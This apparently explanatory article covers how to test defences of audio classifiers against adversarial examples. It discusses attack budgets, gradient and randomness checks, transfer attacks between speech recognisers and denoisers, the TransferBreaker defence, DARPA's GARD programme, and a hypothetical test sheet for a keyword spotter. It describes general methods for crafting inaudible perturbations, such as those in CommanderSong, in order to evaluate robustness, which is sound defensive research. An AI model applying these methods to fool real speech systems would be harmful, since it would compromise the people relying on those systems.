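A cell 10 decibels over the limit therefore shrinks to 32% of its amplitude and keeps its phase. The limit applies to a perturbation of the waveform, so the result is still a playable sound. Because listeners in earlier studies had heard perturbations that met the standard thresholds, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered every threshold by a further 12 decibels. They then played 15 audio and multimedia researchers a clean clip, its attacked version and a third clip, and asked which of the first two the third matched. The participants were right 59% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

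A test should cover several attack budgets, because true accuracy cannot rise when the attacker has a larger budget. This check would have caught the impossible ESC-50 result of Liao and colleagues. Random noise at each budget is another useful control. If it does as much damage as the attack, either the attack's search has failed or the budget is so large that the experiment no longer measures adversarial robustness.

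### Gradients and the search

The attack should compute gradients through the classifier, the defence and the front end, back to the samples that the attacker can change. This is straightforward for a log-mel model, since every step has a usable derivative. A step without one needs a differentiable approximation, and a poor approximation can be badly misleading, as the vocoder in front of the speaker classifier shows. To check the approximation, Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking an undefended model that contains the same non-differentiable step. If that attack fails too, its failure against the defence is not evidence of robustness.

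Differentiable code can still produce useless gradients. Full-SubNet+ seemed by far the most robust of the four denoisers that Schwarzer and colleagues attacked, but the norm of its gradient often exceeded 10³⁰ during the attack, which made the search numerically unstable. The researchers attributed its robustness to this instability and not to its design. A tester who records the gradient's norm can spot the problem early, then try an attack that needs no gradient.

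A randomised defence needs a test in two stages. Carlini and colleagues advise first fixing a single random draw and confirming that the attack succeeds against it. If the attack fails, it probably has a fault, which averaging would only hide. Once the attack works, the tester turns the randomness back on, averages the gradient over several draws at each step, and measures accuracy on new draws. Joshi and colleagues described neither stage for their smoothed speaker classifier, so its 97.7% accuracy remains uncertain.

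The search also needs a suitable loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that several evaluations used losses whose best possible value did not guarantee a successful attack, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. In audio, for example, Schwarzer and colleagues found that an attack on denoisers that aimed for a large squared error often just made the network leave the background noise in, so the speech remained intelligible. Delaying the output by a few milliseconds would also produce a large error without making the speech harder to understand.

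When STOI, a measure of speech intelligibility, was used as the loss instead, lowering it made the speech unintelligible. Raising it towards a chosen sentence worked less well. Some outputs scored above 0.5 for that sentence, although listeners could make out at most a faint robotic trace of it.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack that targets the whole defence and making it more complex only if it fails. Their successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences, and a simple attack is easier to debug.

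The tester can check whether the attack has run for long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it succeeds more often. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, and that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The main attack on the speaker classifiers used seven steps.

An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed on every recording. This check exposed the faulty evaluation of the temporal-dependency detector. A success rate of 100% shows only that the attack works, so the useful result is the size of the perturbation it needed.

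When a tester has run several attacks, the score should count a recording as correct only if the model withstands all of them:

robust accuracy = average over x of min over attacks a of [f(a(x)) = y]

The square brackets equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two attacks each reduce accuracy to 60% but fool entirely different recordings. An attacker who can choose between them for each recording reduces accuracy to 20%, but averaging the two results would give 60%.

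### Clean accuracy, datasets and front ends

Robust accuracy means little without clean accuracy. One speaker classifier that Joshi and colleagues trained withstood FGSM at the perturbation budget used in training but misclassified more than half of the clean recordings. For a detector, the equivalent of clean accuracy is the false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never rejects a genuine input, but useless if it catches most attacks by rejecting many genuine inputs. A report of certified results also needs to state the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the space that the certificate covers.

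Testing on one dataset is not enough either, as the differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed. In audio, the tester should also vary the front end while keeping the recordings the same. Otherwise a property of one spectrogram can be mistaken for a property of sound. Nafez and colleagues came close to this by training four recognisers on the same recordings in each of three languages. Two of the recognisers take log-mel spectrograms as input and two take waveforms, but the networks also differ in other ways.

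Publishing the code and the trained model lets others find mistakes that the first team missed. Carlini and Wagner could not obtain code for seven of the ten detectors they tested. Carlini and colleagues report that in the later study of nine ICLR defences, re-implementation took five times as long as the security testing.

### Attacks made on another model

If a defence's gradients are unreliable, a tester can make adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the defended one. Carlini and colleagues recommend such transfer attacks because the defence cannot obstruct a search that never uses the defended model's gradient. The tester should choose a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, and examples that fool the source model with high confidence. On images, adversarial examples often transfer between networks with different designs and different training data.

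Quiet perturbations of sound transfer much less reliably. In their survey, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues report that examples found by optimisation rarely worked on a second speech recogniser, even when both had the same architecture, settings, random seed and training data. They attribute this to small random differences in calculations on graphics processors, which lead the two networks to learn different decision boundaries. That cannot be the whole explanation, because image networks train on the same kind of hardware.

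CommanderSong, the attack that hides commands in pop songs, was a partial exception. Its examples transferred from the open-source recogniser Kaldi to the commercial system iFlytek, but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues suspect that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model, which would make the two systems similar. A second survey, *SoK* (2021), however, puts more weight on the robustness of the perturbation than on the similarity of the models. CommanderSong's designers had made their examples robust by adding random noise during the search, whereas the examples that Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested may have fitted DeepSpeech too closely.

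Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, traced the poor transfer of targeted attacks to six factors:

- the type of input
- the use of MFCCs
- the use of recurrent networks
- the type of output
- the size of the vocabulary
- the length of the sequence

Longer target sentences could make attacks less likely to transfer. If each of 20 characters in a chosen sentence transferred independently with a probability of 90%, the whole sentence would transfer only 12% of the time. A keyword spotter produces one label, so it would not have this protection.

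Long outputs cannot explain every failure to transfer, because the attacks on denoisers had no target sentence and also did not transfer. The table shows how Schwarzer and colleagues' perturbations changed each denoiser's effect on the intelligibility of speech. A positive figure means the output was more intelligible than the input, and the average without an attack was about 0.04.

| Attack made on | Tried on Demucs | Tried on Full-SubNet+ | Tried on FRCRN | Tried on MP-SENet |
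|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | −1.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Full-SubNet+ | 0.05 | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| FRCRN | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.99 | 0.08 |
| MP-SENet | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −1.25 |

A perturbation that turned one denoiser's output into gibberish had essentially no effect on the others. To help the attacker, Schwarzer and colleagues then optimised the perturbation on two versions of Demucs, restored the looser masking thresholds, and tested it on a third version. That version's output got slightly worse but stayed intelligible. Background noise made transfer easier, probably because it can hide a louder perturbation. An earlier study of denoisers found that perturbations do transfer, but it allowed audible ones.

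A failed transfer attack is poor evidence that an audio defence works, because the same examples might also have failed on an undefended model. Testers can check this by running them on an undefended network that has the target's design but started from different random weights. Only the difference between the two results is evidence about the defence. A successful transfer is more informative, especially if a direct attack with the same budget failed, because the direct attack must then have been flawed.

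Adversarial examples sometimes transfer well between audio models. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which examples made on small speaker-verification networks fooled larger ones. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj found in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* that recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech are unusually vulnerable to transferred attacks. Many organisations now fine-tune public models of this kind, so an attacker may already have a model closely related to the one they want to fool.

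Nafez and colleagues measured this risk. They fine-tuned four public recognisers on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic and attacked each with perturbations made on its original public version. The attacks raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Even after 1,000 hours of fine-tuning on Polish parliamentary speech, the error rate under attack was about 82%, only four or five points lower than after 30 hours. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues cautioned in their survey that adversarial examples might transfer between a model and its fine-tuned version, and that caveat has proved important.

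Their defence, TransferBreaker, fine-tunes the recogniser on perturbations of two kinds. Some come from the public model alone. Others use a mixture of gradients that starts with the public model and gradually shifts until the new model has equal weight. With ℓ as the usual loss, f as the new model and y as the correct transcript, training minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + 4 · ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² / d

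Here h gives the new model's internal representation of a recording, h₀ gives the public model's, and d is the number of values in each. The last term keeps the new model's representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of clean speech.

The next table averages word error rates over three recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, except in the last column, which covers only two of the recognisers. "Public-model training" uses only perturbations made on the public model, while standard adversarial fine-tuning uses perturbations made on the model as it trains.

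| Training | No attack | Attack made on the public model | Attack made on a copy with the same defence | Attack made on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | – | – |
| Public-model training | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% | 65.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% | 57.8% |

Public-model training looks best against perturbations from the public model and worst against the other two attacks. TransferBreaker's lead over standard adversarial fine-tuning shrinks from nearly 14 points to 1.9 when the attacker trains a copy with the same defence, and disappears when the attack uses the model itself. A tester who tried only the public model would have recommended the wrong defence for a system whose weights might leak.

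Even the lead of 1.9 points is uncertain. An attack that combined six checkpoints of the attacker's copy raised TransferBreaker's error rate on Polish by about two points, roughly the size of that lead, and Nafez and colleagues do not report how standard adversarial fine-tuning performs under the same attack. Testing with copies also understates the danger of a leak. When the attacker's copy had the same training data as the target and differed only in its random seed, the error rate was still 8 or 9 points lower than under a direct attack.

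### GARD, Armory and the missing leaderboard

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to make tests like these comparable across different kinds of input. In 2019 it launched GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme that funded the speaker-recognition study by Joshi and colleagues. Its test platform, Armory, combines a dataset, a model, an attack and a defence in one repeatable experiment. The tasks covered photographs, satellite images, video and audio. The audio tasks included speaker identification and transcription, both on LibriSpeech.

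A common task made defences easier to compare, but testers still had to decide how to attack them. In one of GARD's tasks, the vocoder was either the best defence or close to the worst, depending on the gradient the tester used. Software can run an adaptive attack repeatedly, but someone still has to design it. Armory is open source, and in 2024 DARPA was handing the programme's results to the Pentagon's artificial-intelligence office.

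Audio does not appear to have an equivalent of RobustBench, a benchmark with one budget, one standard attack and a public record of corrections. For CIFAR-10, everyone can agree on a pixel range and a budget of 8/255. An audio leaderboard would need rules for loudness, clip length and where the perturbation enters.

Transcription would also need a different standard attack. Nafez and colleagues found that two of AutoAttack's four components do not suit speech recognition, because they rely on a ranking of class scores or a boundary between classes. They kept a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient. Square Attack changes random square patches of an image, so for speech they changed squares of the spectrogram and converted the result back into a waveform. When the attacks were transferred to TransferBreaker, this reduced AutoAttack did less damage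 than their own version of PGD in all six comparisons.

Keyword spotting would be an easier place to start, because a keyword spotter gives each clip one label from a short list, as a CIFAR-10 classifier does with images. The full AutoAttack can run on the clip's waveform, provided the front end is part of the model. The leaderboard would still need to update a defence's score when a specialised attack produces a lower one, as RobustBench does.

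### A test sheet for a keyword spotter

A hypothetical CIFAR-10 defence adds random noise to a picture, rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels and passes the result through a small denoising network. Its designers report 60% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Another team places it between the log-mel front end and the classifier of a keyword spotter trained on Speech Commands.

The team first has to retune the defence for audio. If the spectrogram maps 80 decibels onto pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically changes each cell by about 8 decibels, and the rounding levels are about 5 decibels apart. Settings that barely affect a photograph could damage a quiet consonant. The team should choose new settings on separate validation recordings and retrain the denoiser on spectrograms.

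| Item | What the team does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The attacker wants any wrong word and knows everything except the random draws | The result depends on secret weights |
| Point of attack | Alters the 16 kHz waveform, then clips and rounds it to 16 bits | The attack works only on the spectrogram |
| Budget | Uses SNRs of 40, 30 and 20 dB, or ε of 0.0005, 0.0016 and 0.005 for a clip at a level of 0.05 | Accuracy rises as the perturbation gets louder |
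| Audibility | Checks masking thresholds and asks listeners to identify the word | Listeners hear a different word |
| Gradient | Uses exact gradients except for rounding, where it compares the identity function with a smooth curve | The two stand-ins give very different scores |
| Randomness | Fixes one draw, then averages 20 draws per step and scores on new ones | The attack fails on the fixed draw |
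| Search | Runs PGD for 500 steps from five random starts, then for 1,000 steps on a subset | Accuracy falls again with more steps |
| No limit | Removes the budget for 100 clips | Any clip keeps its correct label |
| Other attacks | Tries random noise, Square Attack and examples made on an undefended spotter | Any of them beats PGD |
| Score | Counts the clips out of 1,000 that survive every attack, and reports clean accuracy | The report gives only an average over attacks |
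| Comparison | Tests an undefended spotter and an adversarially trained one in the same way | The undefended spotter also survives |
| Repetition | Repeats the test on ESC-50, with a waveform network, and on CIFAR-10 | The ranking of defences changes |

Clips labelled "silence" need separate treatment because their level can be close to zero, in which case the formula would allow the attacker almost no change. The team could give these clips a small fixed budget and report accuracy on them separately. With 1,000 clips, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points, so smaller differences between defences could easily be due to chance.

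Suppose the first attack approximates the whole defence as the identity function and leaves 68% accuracy at 30 decibels. The same attack still leaves 25% with no limit on the perturbation, so the team knows the attack is faulty. Using exact gradients through the denoiser, averaged over the noise, lowers accuracy to 31% at 30 decibels and 0% with no limit. At 30 decibels, the undefended spotter scores 2% and the adversarially trained one 45%, so the defence helps, but less than adversarial training does.

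The team would then use the CIFAR-10 result to interpret the 31%. If the repaired attack also lowers the designers' 60% to, say, 35%, the original claim was too high and the drop on audio needs no special explanation. If the image score stays near 60% and clearly above that of adversarial training, the defence's advantage did not transfer to audio. The team would then compare the log-mel and waveform versions to see whether the front end is responsible.
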